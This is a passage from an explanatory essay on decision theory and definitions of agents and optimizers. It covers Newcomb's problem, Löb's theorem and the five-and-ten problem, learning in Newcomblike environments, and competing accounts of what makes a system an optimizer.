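compared with 0.3 for left. If an experimenter lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change through repeated trials goes left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time. If both changes happen together, right is again the better choice.

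Experiments can also show what the mouse values for its own sake. The experimenter makes the chance of finding cheese independent of the mouse's position, then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Another test removes all effects of the mouse's decision. If the mouse still changed its policy when the cheese moved, it would not be acting for the consequences.

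The paper proves that its algorithms correctly identify all decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. These experiments can change either w or u. Moving the cheese changes only w, because the mouse still likes cheese. If the utility variable is instead the reward in a training program, changing how it depends on the outcome gives the system a new goal. An ability to adapt therefore does not by itself show that a system accepts new goals, since the tea agent passes the test by responding to the wiring alone.

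### Finished systems and the processes that made them

Under this definition, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where we draw its boundaries. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it stays fixed after training.

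In the comments on *discovering agents*, an online summary of the paper, the researcher Ryan Carey objects that the test requires knowing in advance what counts as a policy. Carey doubts there is an objectively right answer about whether a spinal reflex or an ant's decision to fight counts, and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard agents are to identify. A co-author of the paper replies that repeated situations offer a natural dividing line. A policy stays fixed during a round but can adapt between rounds, while an ordinary variable can change within a round. By this reasoning, a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The co-author would like to separate such cases from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again.

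Another commenter points out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so the line between rounds does not work for them. The paper acknowledges a related problem with its diagrams. If a model leaves out the variable that an agent values, the algorithm labels one of that variable's causes as the utility instead. The method's results therefore depend on which variables the modeller includes.

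*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes when a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs that guide its actions in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. This interpretation does not depend on the machine's origin. However, even a machine without outputs can be interpreted this way, with "actions" that affect the imagined problem but nothing in the real world. Such a machine could not be an agent by the adaptation test, because the machine has no actions whose effects an experimenter could change.

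### Preferences in the task or in the rule

*game theory without argmax part 1* argues for placing preferences in the choice rule. Nardo imagines a robot that we know maximizes either paperclips or happy humans, but we don't know which. We do know the future w(a) that each option a would lead to. Let p count the paperclips in a future and h the happy humans. Two accounts of the robot predict the same choices. On what Nardo calls the subjective account, the robot's rule is argmax, but we don't know whether its task is p(w(a)) or h(w(a)). On the objective account, the task is w, which we know, but we don't know whether the rule is "argmax of p(w(a))" or "argmax of h(w(a))".

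Nardo prefers the objective account partly because it puts the environment in the task and everything specific to the robot in the rule, which matches the physical situation. The subjective account, taken literally, makes all agents alike and attributes their different behaviour to different environments. It also suggests that the world contains utilities that every rational agent seeks. These are reasons not to read too much into the notation, and someone who writes u and w separately already avoids the problem. Nardo admits that the distinction between the two accounts is informal.

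The experimental argument is stronger. On the objective account, we can determine the task by examining the environment, and the rule by placing the robot in different environments and recording its choices. On the subjective account, the task includes the robot's preferences, which the experimenter does not control. With the drinks machine, four trials are enough to record an agent's choices under all four wirings, which determines the complete rule. The trials do not determine how the rule divides into an operation and a utility function. An agent that likes tea and maximizes utility makes the same choices as one that dislikes tea and minimizes utility, since argmax with u and argmin with −u select the same options.

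The trials can also show that no utility function fits, as different wine lists did for the restaurant guest. For Nardo, we should therefore discover whether an agent has a utility function instead of building that assumption into the formalism. A defender of the subjective account can run the same trials and reach the same conclusion, so this approach has the advantage of keeping the assumption visible but makes no extra predictions.

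Nardo adds that the objective account is easier to represent on a computer. With n options and m outcomes, a consequence map takes n log₂ m bits, or two bits for the drinks machine, whereas an arbitrary real-valued function needs infinitely many. This matters for embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about and must run on physical hardware. A reader called the comparison unfair, because with finitely many outcomes a utility function with a finite description can reproduce the behaviour of the general rule. If there are infinitely many outcomes, as when they vary continuously, the consequence map may need infinitely many bits too. The reader's objection holds for ordinary maximizers, because with finitely many outcomes and no chance involved, only the ranking of outcomes affects the choice, so whole-number scores are enough. For tea and coffee, the scores 0 and 1 cover every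 strict preference.

### Goals without a utility function

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo proposes that we think of goals as goal-models rather than utility functions. A goal-model represents how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how it thinks the world is. Ngo calls the idea unfinished and says he does not know exactly what a world-model is. Provisionally, he treats both kinds of model as generative models, which produce predictions of observations and actions. Because beliefs and goals then have the same form, an agent can compare them and reduce the distance between them.

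Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function has to score every possible state of the world, so typical examples use simple features, such as the quantities of goods that a household consumes. A goal-model, such as an architect's idea of a great cathedral, includes how all the parts fit together. But it may not specify how far a given building falls short, or whether a 50% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another. The architect keeps making changes that bring the building closer to the ideal. A rocket locked onto a target also checks and corrects its course without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be.

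Steering by small corrections works best close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a major company is too far away for this and must first choose between plans. Ngo traces the standards for such choices to people's conceptions of themselves, such as "I'm successful", which they constantly try to maintain. When a commenter asks what makes some of these identities preferable to others, Ngo answers that the preferred ones fit better with earlier identities, in a chain that ultimately goes back to what the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past.

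A goal-model can leave some choices open. Suppose a controller has a target temperature of 20 degrees for a room. If the room is at 18 degrees, the target implies that the controller should heat it. But the target doesn't determine whether the controller should choose a certain 19 degrees or a coin toss between 20 and 16, because utility functions with the same ideal can rank these options differently. If utility falls by 1 for every degree away from the target, the certain option is better, with an expected utility of −1 against −2 for the coin toss. If utility is 1 at exactly 20 degrees and 0 otherwise, the coin toss is better, with an expected utility of ½ against 0.

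If goals are goal-models, the definition of an optimizer would change so that the algorithm takes a goal-model m instead of u(w(a)), along with a consequence map w unless it already has one, and returns an action. If m assigns a probability to every outcome, that probability can serve as a score, and the algorithm again maximizes a function of the actions. One commenter notes that a goal-model sometimes yields only a partial or approximate ranking of outcomes, or one limited to a certain area. The condition f(A(f)) ≥ sup f − ε then has no function f to apply to, so the definition would need another standard of success, such as reaching an outcome within a given distance of the ideal.

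Another commenter describes a system that takes a goal as input without using a utility function. A decision transformer learns from records of games to predict what players do. Conditioned on the player eventually winning, it predicts the next move and plays it. This may not be the move most likely to win. Suppose that in 100 recorded games, players made a common move 90 times and won 45 of those games (50%), and made a rare move 10 times and won 9 (90%). Although the rare move wins more often, 45 of the 54 winning games contain the common one. A system that imitates the winners therefore plays the common move five times out of six, even if the records accurately reflect each move's chances. The system takes winning as its goal, but it is not an optimizer for that goal if the tolerance is less than 40 percentage points in the chance of winning.

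## When actions have no well-defined payoff function

Computing the score u(w(a)) requires a consequence map w that gives an outcome for every action, including those the agent never takes. For the drinks machine, anyone can work out w by tracing the wires. But when an agent is part of the world it acts on, its own choice is one of the facts it reasons about, so it may be unclear what w is or whether it exists.

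### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) claim that an agent inside its world has to optimize an environment that is "not of type 'function'". They explain this with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him, the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. He can hold the whole game in his mind, work out what each sequence of presses would produce, and choose the best one. Because he isn't in the game, he never has to predict himself.

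Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. Her decision is an event in that world, and only one decision ever happens, so it's unclear what it means for that decision to be better than the alternatives. Emmy is also smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it, and the world may contain copies of her or people who can predict her.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is a formal version of Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

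The difficulty is plainest when the world is deterministic. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic agent in such a world will take exactly one action. If we write w as a table with one row per action, the facts about the world fill in only the row for that action. To fill in the others, a theory has to describe a world in which a deterministic program returns something other than its actual output. The paper argues that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed.

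### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have two main proposals for the missing rows, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both in a common form. Let s be a hidden state of the world that the action does not cause, although the two may be correlated, and let v(s, a) be the expected utility of action a in state s. The two theories maximize these functions:

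evidential: f(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · v(s, a)

causal: f(a) = Σₛ P(s) · v(s, a)

Evidential decision theory treats the action a as evidence about the hidden state s, so it uses the probability of s given a. Causal decision theory uses the same probability of s for every action, because the action has no effect on s.

The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take one box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. In Python, the two objective functions are:

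```python
def payoff(full, choice):
    opaque = 1_000_000 if full else 0
    return opaque + (1_000 if choice == "two" else 0)

def evidential(choice):
    p = 0.99 if choice == "one" else 0.01
    return p * payoff(True, choice) + (1 - p) * payoff(False, choice)

def causal(choice, p=0.5):
    return p * payoff(True, choice) + (1 - p) * payoff(False, choice)
```

The evidential function gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one box and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 for two. In the causal function, p is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, and it is the same for both choices. The default of 0.5 is arbitrary, because two boxes score exactly 1,000 more at every credence:

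| Credence that the box is full | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

The `argmax` loop from the beginning returns "one" when given `evidential` and "two" when given `causal`, and each answer is correct for the function it was given. The dispute is over which function to use, which the definition of an optimizer doesn't specify.

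Defenders of two-boxing argue that the money is already in the box or not, so leaving $1,000 behind cannot help. Defenders of one-boxing reply that if the agent is more likely to take an action in some states than in others, the action is evidence about the state, regardless of what causes what. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. The theories diverge even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate, because with these sums the evidential function favours one box once accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems with this structure are common, for example when employers judge whether an applicant is trustworthy.

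Other cases count against the evidential function. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent is deciding whether to pet a kitten. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −100. If 20% of people who pet kittens have the parasite, compared with 10% of people who don't, the evidential scores are −19 for petting and −10 for not petting. The agent therefore doesn't pet the kitten, even though petting kittens doesn't give anyone the parasite. The causal function scores petting 1 higher than not petting.

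Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who exploits this weakness. An agent faces a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming, and who can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying implies a loss of $100 million and refusing implies a loss of $150 million, so the evidential function ranks paying higher, even though paying has no influence on the scandal. An agent that reasons this way loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal.

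Everitt and colleagues note that both theories fit into Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which takes as given a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. Somebody therefore has to decide whether these distributions should be evidential, causal or something else. The evidential function is undefined for an action with probability zero. The causal function requires a diagram of causes in which a single node stands for the action, but an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that may overheat if it computes too much. A diagram without the transistors may leave out this side effect of deciding.

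### Changing the output of an algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein favour a third function, from the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It treats a choice as the output of an algorithm and evaluates what would happen if the algorithm returned a different output wherever it runs. Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma then compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, as Nardo suggested for exact copies. If Newcomb's predictor works by running the agent's program, the prediction changes with the choice, so taking one box has the higher payoff. The scandal does not change with the choice, because it does not depend on the algorithm.

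To compute this function, the agent must find everything in the world that depends on its algorithm. A copy may be written in another programming language, and another player may imitate the agent only 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider an approach that doesn't require a separate search for copies. If the agent has the source code of the world and of itself, it can look for mathematical proofs of statements such as "if my program returns a, the world returns outcome o". Such a proof must account for every copy that affects the outcome, including copies that are hard to recognize.

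This is an optimizer with program access of the most complete kind. It also runs into a problem that no ordinary optimizer has.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note and cares only about the money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, two short programs describe the whole situation, and each can refer to the other's code:

```
world():
    return agent()

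agent():
    search for a proof, up to some length, of a sentence of the form
        "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
        with x greater than y
    if the search finds one, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The possible values of x and y are 0, 5 and 10. The agent returns 5 if the search is long enough, even though from outside the world looks like a function that returns 5 if the agent chooses 5 and 10 if it chooses 10. We would expect there to be no proof that 5 is better, so the search should fail and the agent should return 10.

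The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be this sentence:

"If agent() = 5 then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then world() = 0."

The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof that the five is better, and the agent returns 5.
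2. The world returns what the agent returns, so world() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out. It thus proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
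5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and P is true, because the agent does take the five. The mistake is to treat "if agent() = 10 then world() = 0" as information about what the agent would get by taking the ten. The sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and it doesn't take the ten because it has proved the sentence. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the proof easier to find. Checking the proof doesn't help either, because the proof is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a post that credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and follows them if they are valid. A malicious helper can give this agent a valid spurious proof.

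Löb's theorem covers proof searches of unlimited length, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version by Andrew Critch for proofs of length at most k, which gives the same kind of conclusion once k is large enough. This version implies that two copies of a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates will both find the proof and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that such programs need not check whether they are copies of each other. Like the agent with the two notes, these programs make a sentence true by proving it, but their sentence describes an outcome they would want.

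People seem to avoid this trap. Someone who is certain to take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as "I'd only take the five if I had gone blind". These beliefs are harmless because they make the $5 look bad, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something they do not yet understand.

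### Repairs and their costs

The agent above treats the two notes differently, because it takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten otherwise. A fairer agent looks for any proofs about the two notes, shortest first, and takes whichever note they imply is better. It takes the ten, because the genuine proofs are very short in this world. But spurious proofs can be short too. Replacing the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse makes the genuine proofs longer but barely lengthens the spurious ones.

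Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly which search orders make an agent take $5 instead of $10. The agent tries possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, which it knows, and records the first one it can prove. It may consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement has a proof. If ties go to the ten, his theorem implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tries for the ten is below 5 and also below the first it tries for the five. Suppose it tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If the system proved that the agent won't take the ten, every statement about the ten's payoff would be provable, so the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it does prove that the agent won't take the ten,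 and the agent takes the five.

The remedy is to start the search with the highest possible payoff for every action. If the system could then prove that the agent won't take some action, that action would appear to have the highest payoff, so the agent would take it and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system proves only truths, so no such proof can exist. Benson-Tilsen shows that only this search order guarantees the best action for agents of this kind.

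Vladimir Nesov had earlier proposed a rule with the same effect, known as playing chicken with the universe: if the system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), an agent with this rule faces a perfect Newcomb predictor that runs the agent's own code. The system can prove from the world's code that one box yields 1,000,000 and two boxes yield 1,000. Suppose it also proved that one box yields 42. Together, the two values for one box would imply that the agent does not take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, and the system would again have proved a falsehood. So a sound system proves only the correct values, and the agent takes one box.

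The rule requires a halting oracle, which no real computer has. The agent also deliberately limits its own self-knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen does not know whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its code. The method extends poorly to agents that reason with probabilities. It also does not cover actions whose payoff the system cannot prove, and Slepnev's agent gives up when it encounters one.

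*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds to a suggestion by Garrabrant, roughly that proof length could separate spurious conditionals from genuine ones. In its example, action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. Mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should pay 10. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent never finds the proof it needs and takes action 2. There is also a short proof that action 1 would pay 0. The agent would take action 1 only if Peano arithmetic had proved its own consistency, and it could do that only if it were inconsistent.

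Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem follows from three standard rules about knowledge or belief, together with self-referential sentences, and constructs two logics that avoid it. Any such logic must give up one of the rules or self-reference. Provability in Peano arithmetic satisfies all three rules and allows self-reference, so an agent that searches for ordinary proofs cannot avoid the theorem.

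An agent can also remain uncertain about its own choice. This at least avoids a division by zero, because the probability of an outcome given an action is

P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a),

which becomes 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take a. Everitt and colleagues accordingly require that the agent's model give every action a positive probability. However, a defined number may still be a bad guide. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably broken, so going right looks terrible, and the agent keeps going left for that reason alone.

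Experience can correct such beliefs if the agent sometimes takes a random action and records the result, a method called epsilon-exploration. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even then, a random action can have different consequences from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's character, or source code. An unpredictable theft during exploration may go unpunished and look profitable, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy doesn't get the job.

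The last repair is to compute the payoffs from outside the world, as we did when we called the five-and-ten world a function. We could replace `agent` with a program that always returns 5, then with one that always returns 10, and run the world each time. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives correct payoffs if the world reacts only to what the agent chooses. But somebody must first decide which parts of the world to replace, and Demski and Garrabrant remark that separating the agent from the world in this way is most of the work. In Newcomb's problem, replacing only the program that faces the boxes gives the causal answer, which is to take both boxes. Replacing the predictor's copy as well gives a payoff of a million for taking one box.

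### When the objective depends on the optimizer

The security guard's payoffs depend on how the guard makes decisions as well as on what the guard does. Soares and Fallenstein retell a game of Slepnev's with this feature. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human, who has heard that the program predicts people perfectly, writes 9. The program predicts this, so its objective function gives 1 for the number 1 and 0 for every other number. It returns the exact argmax and earns $1. The objective function's maximum was only 1 because the human expected the program to optimize.

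A change of option space sometimes helps. Suppose a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and does so only if sure that the agent will pay. We can score the agent's actions after the virus is active, or we can score its policy before the researcher decides. In millions of dollars, the scores are:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
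| Action, once the virus is active | −100 | −150 |
| Policy, before the researcher decides | −100 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes over actions pays the researcher, and so attracts the blackmail. Updateless decision theory maximizes over policies instead, because an agent that does this refuses to pay and the researcher therefore doesn't blackmail it.

The same can happen without threats. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Suppose she draws a low card and Bob would say ½ if she hid it. She would then lose 25 cents by hiding it and nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50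 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows any card.

Demski and Garrabrant object that updateless decision theory requires a policy to cover every situation in advance. An agent smaller than its world will meet situations it never thought of.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens if an agent tries to learn such an objective from experience. In its Newcomblike decision processes, rewards and later states may depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action, as well as on the action it takes. One of the paper's motivating examples is a self-driving car. Careful driving may work well in a trial, when other drivers don't know what to expect, but badly once they learn that self-driving cars always give way and start cutting the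 cars off.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small numbers. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the other box always contains 5. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

two boxes: 10p + 5

average for the whole policy: p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any fixed policy, taking two boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the average payoff rises with p, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, compared with 5 for always taking two.

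A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, updates it after each attempt, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes must be among the best ones *given that the agent follows this policy*. In their Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner cannot settle on the best policy. If the predictor instead guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably, the reward depends only on the action, as in an ordinary learning problem. With the sums from earlier, the rewards would average 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so the learner would take one box.

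Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent stays in Damascus with probability d or flees to Aleppo. Death predicts this policy and waits in Damascus with the same probability d. Surviving is worth 10, so staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. Whichever city the agent favours is the worse choice, and the only ratifiable policy is d = ½. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate almost every time and explores with a small, shrinking probability. It never comes close to an even split, so it cannot converge if it explores forever.

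Learners that randomize more smoothly often do better. A softmax learner gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities and gradually becomes more decisive. In simulations of a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, a softmax learner reliably found the right policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, as long as it became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and the rewards near this mixture push the learner away from it. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges to this policy.

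Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose an agent plays against a copy that follows the same policy, and each earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because the agent would earn nothing by choosing a against a copy that chooses b. A ratifiable policy here is the same thing as a Nash equilibrium between the agent and its copy, so it is more like a combination of moves that no player wants to leave than like the argmax of a function.

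### What has to be fixed in advance

The requirement f(A(f)) ≥ sup f − ε makes sense only if f assigns a score to every option, including those that A will not return. Numerical software can evaluate f at any point without committing to it. An embedded agent can take only one of its actions, so its options have scores only once we choose a rule for evaluating hypothetical actions, such as the rule from evidential or causal decision theory.

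An action's score must also stay the same whichever algorithm chooses it. Benson-Tilsen's model assumes this by giving two agents the same utility if they make the same choice. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor of actions meets this condition, since everyone who takes one box gets the million. Bell and colleagues' version violates it, because two agents who both take one box on some occasion can have different chances of finding it full.

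Treating policies as the options restores the condition if the world reacts only to the policy, because the expected reward is then an ordinary function of the policy. This function has a maximum if the rewards vary continuously with the policy. If they change discontinuously, it may have no maximum, but Bell and colleagues assume bounded rewards, so some policy still comes within any tolerance ε of the supremum. Treating policies as the options doesn't help if the world reacts to how the agent chooses. For example, if an employer pays a bonus only to agents that decide without comparing options, two programs with identical policies can earn different amounts, so no function of actions or policies gives the correct score for both.

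## Which systems count as optimizers

Defining an optimizer as an algorithm that receives an objective function suits numerical software. But people also call guided missiles, plants and evolution optimizers, although they don't receive an objective function or return an answer. Several writers have proposed criteria for deciding whether such systems count, and a system often meets one criterion but fails another.

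### Solving a problem and steering the environment

*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes systems that solve optimization problems from systems that optimize their environment. The first kind includes gradient descent, linear-program solvers (which maximize or minimize a linear function subject to linear constraints), and SAT solvers (which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true). Humans are an example of the second kind, because their actions reliably push their environment in a certain direction.

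Suppose a bakery can make at most 100 items a day, including at most 60 loaves, and earns a profit of 3 on each loaf and 2 on each cake. A linear-program solver returns the most profitable plan, 60 loaves and 40 cakes for a profit of 260, but doesn't carry it out. If an engineer connected the solver's two outputs to a robot's wheels, the robot would move, but there would be no reason to expect it to head anywhere in particular.

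Skalse's opposite case is a tabular reinforcement learner, a value-based learner like those that faced Newcomb's problem. It stores its reward estimates in a table with an entry for each action in each situation. Over time, its actions systematically push the environment towards rewarded states. But according to Skalse, it runs no internal optimization algorithm, so it is not a solver.

One reader asked why a SAT solver counts as an optimizer, since a formula is either satisfied or not. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers maximize the number of clauses (parts of the formula) that are true. Even for a solver that doesn't do this, the formula's truth value can serve as an objective with scores 0 and 1, as with the Boolean circuits discussed earlier.

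### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) makes a similar distinction. A selection process can try any option, learn how good it is, and try again, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, where every movement counts and affects what the missile can still reach.

The difference matters for Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which is based on the share of all options that are at least as good as the one achieved. For a selection process, the options and the objective are given, so anyone can calculate the share, as with the two-peaked function g. For a missile, the alternatives are flights that never happened. Somebody has to decide which flights were possible, how probable each was, and what the missile's objective is if its circuits don't represent one. The first two decisions resemble filling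 in the missing rows of an embedded agent's consequence map.

Demski looks for a sharper criterion and finds counterexamples to each candidate. One candidate is the quality of feedback. If evaluating an option takes no resources, a search can check them all. If it would take infinite resources, the search has to choose one option using other information, such as the objective's source code, and it becomes pure control. But some standard methods for training neural networks are selection processes even though they get only noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

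Another candidate for distinguishing selection from control is whether early choices affect the value of later ones. A gambler who faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown odds doesn't change those odds by playing, but Demski still considers this a control problem because the gambler keeps the gains and losses from every attempt. He thinks the best candidate is whether only the end result matters or every step does. His counterexample to this is natural selection, which he regards as clearly a selection process even though it never separates a trial phase from the real thing.

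Selection and control can also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller because it plays one real game, in which every move counts, but it finds its moves by selecting among many imagined ones. A search algorithm has limited computing time, so choosing which option to test next is a control problem. Demski therefore suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two classes of systems, and says he is still somewhat confused about this.

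### The bottle cap argument

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan argues against identifying optimizers by their effects alone. On one common type of definition, a system optimizes an objective if the objective's value is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this condition because it greatly increases the amount of water in the bottle, which would probably evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is just a rigid object that a designer chose for this purpose.

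A defender could answer that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer for keeping water in". Filan therefore adds the example of his liver, which is hard to describe in any terms. His bank balance is much higher than it would be without his liver, because he would die and earn no money. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance.

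One reader pointed out that evolution and human designers produced these objects, and proposed counting them as "downstream" from an optimizer. Filan replied that this definition would make even the Earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle whatever anyone did to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances, so the reader suggested that a real optimizer achieves its result in a much wider range, including when opponents try to prevent it.

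The definition also excludes systems that it should include. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go while a master secretly stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would then improve his side's chances, so he doesn't count as optimizing for a win under the definition, even though he chooses each move to make a win more likely. A reader answered that if Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to let the master play would be a shortcoming. That reply assumes Filan knows about the master, and the same reader concedes that agents with mistaken beliefs are hard to account for.

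### Explicit search

Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that somebody could tell whether a program optimizes by reading its code before running it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) propose one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*: a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it doesn't search, but it is a product of optimization because its designer searched through possible shapes.

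Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network, but the finished network usually isn't one. A network that sorts images, for example, calculates a label without comparing plans. Training could nevertheless produce a network that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimizer. They compare this with evolution, which produced both plants, which follow fixed rules, and humans, who compare options.

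Requiring an optimizer to search is different from requiring it to take an objective as input, and some systems meet only one of the two requirements. A chess program that searches for moves meets the search requirement even if its goal is built in and its user can't change it. A program that maximizes −x⁴ + bx − 5 by computing the cube root of b/4 takes its objective as input, in the form of b, but it doesn't search.

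In a comment on Skalse's post, Evan Hubinger proposes calling an optimizer an "agent" if it searches over its own possible actions. By this standard, the bakery's solver is an optimizer but not an agent, because it compares production plans that other people would carry out. A chess program is both, because it compares its own moves. Another commenter observes that every agent would then be a solver in Skalse's sense. Systems that steer their environment without searching would not be agents, however effectively they steered it. Hubinger accepts such results because he generally finds definitions based on mechanism more useful than those based on behaviour.

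### Physical systems with a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead defines an "optimizing system" as a physical system that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed. No part of the system has to represent the target or compare options.

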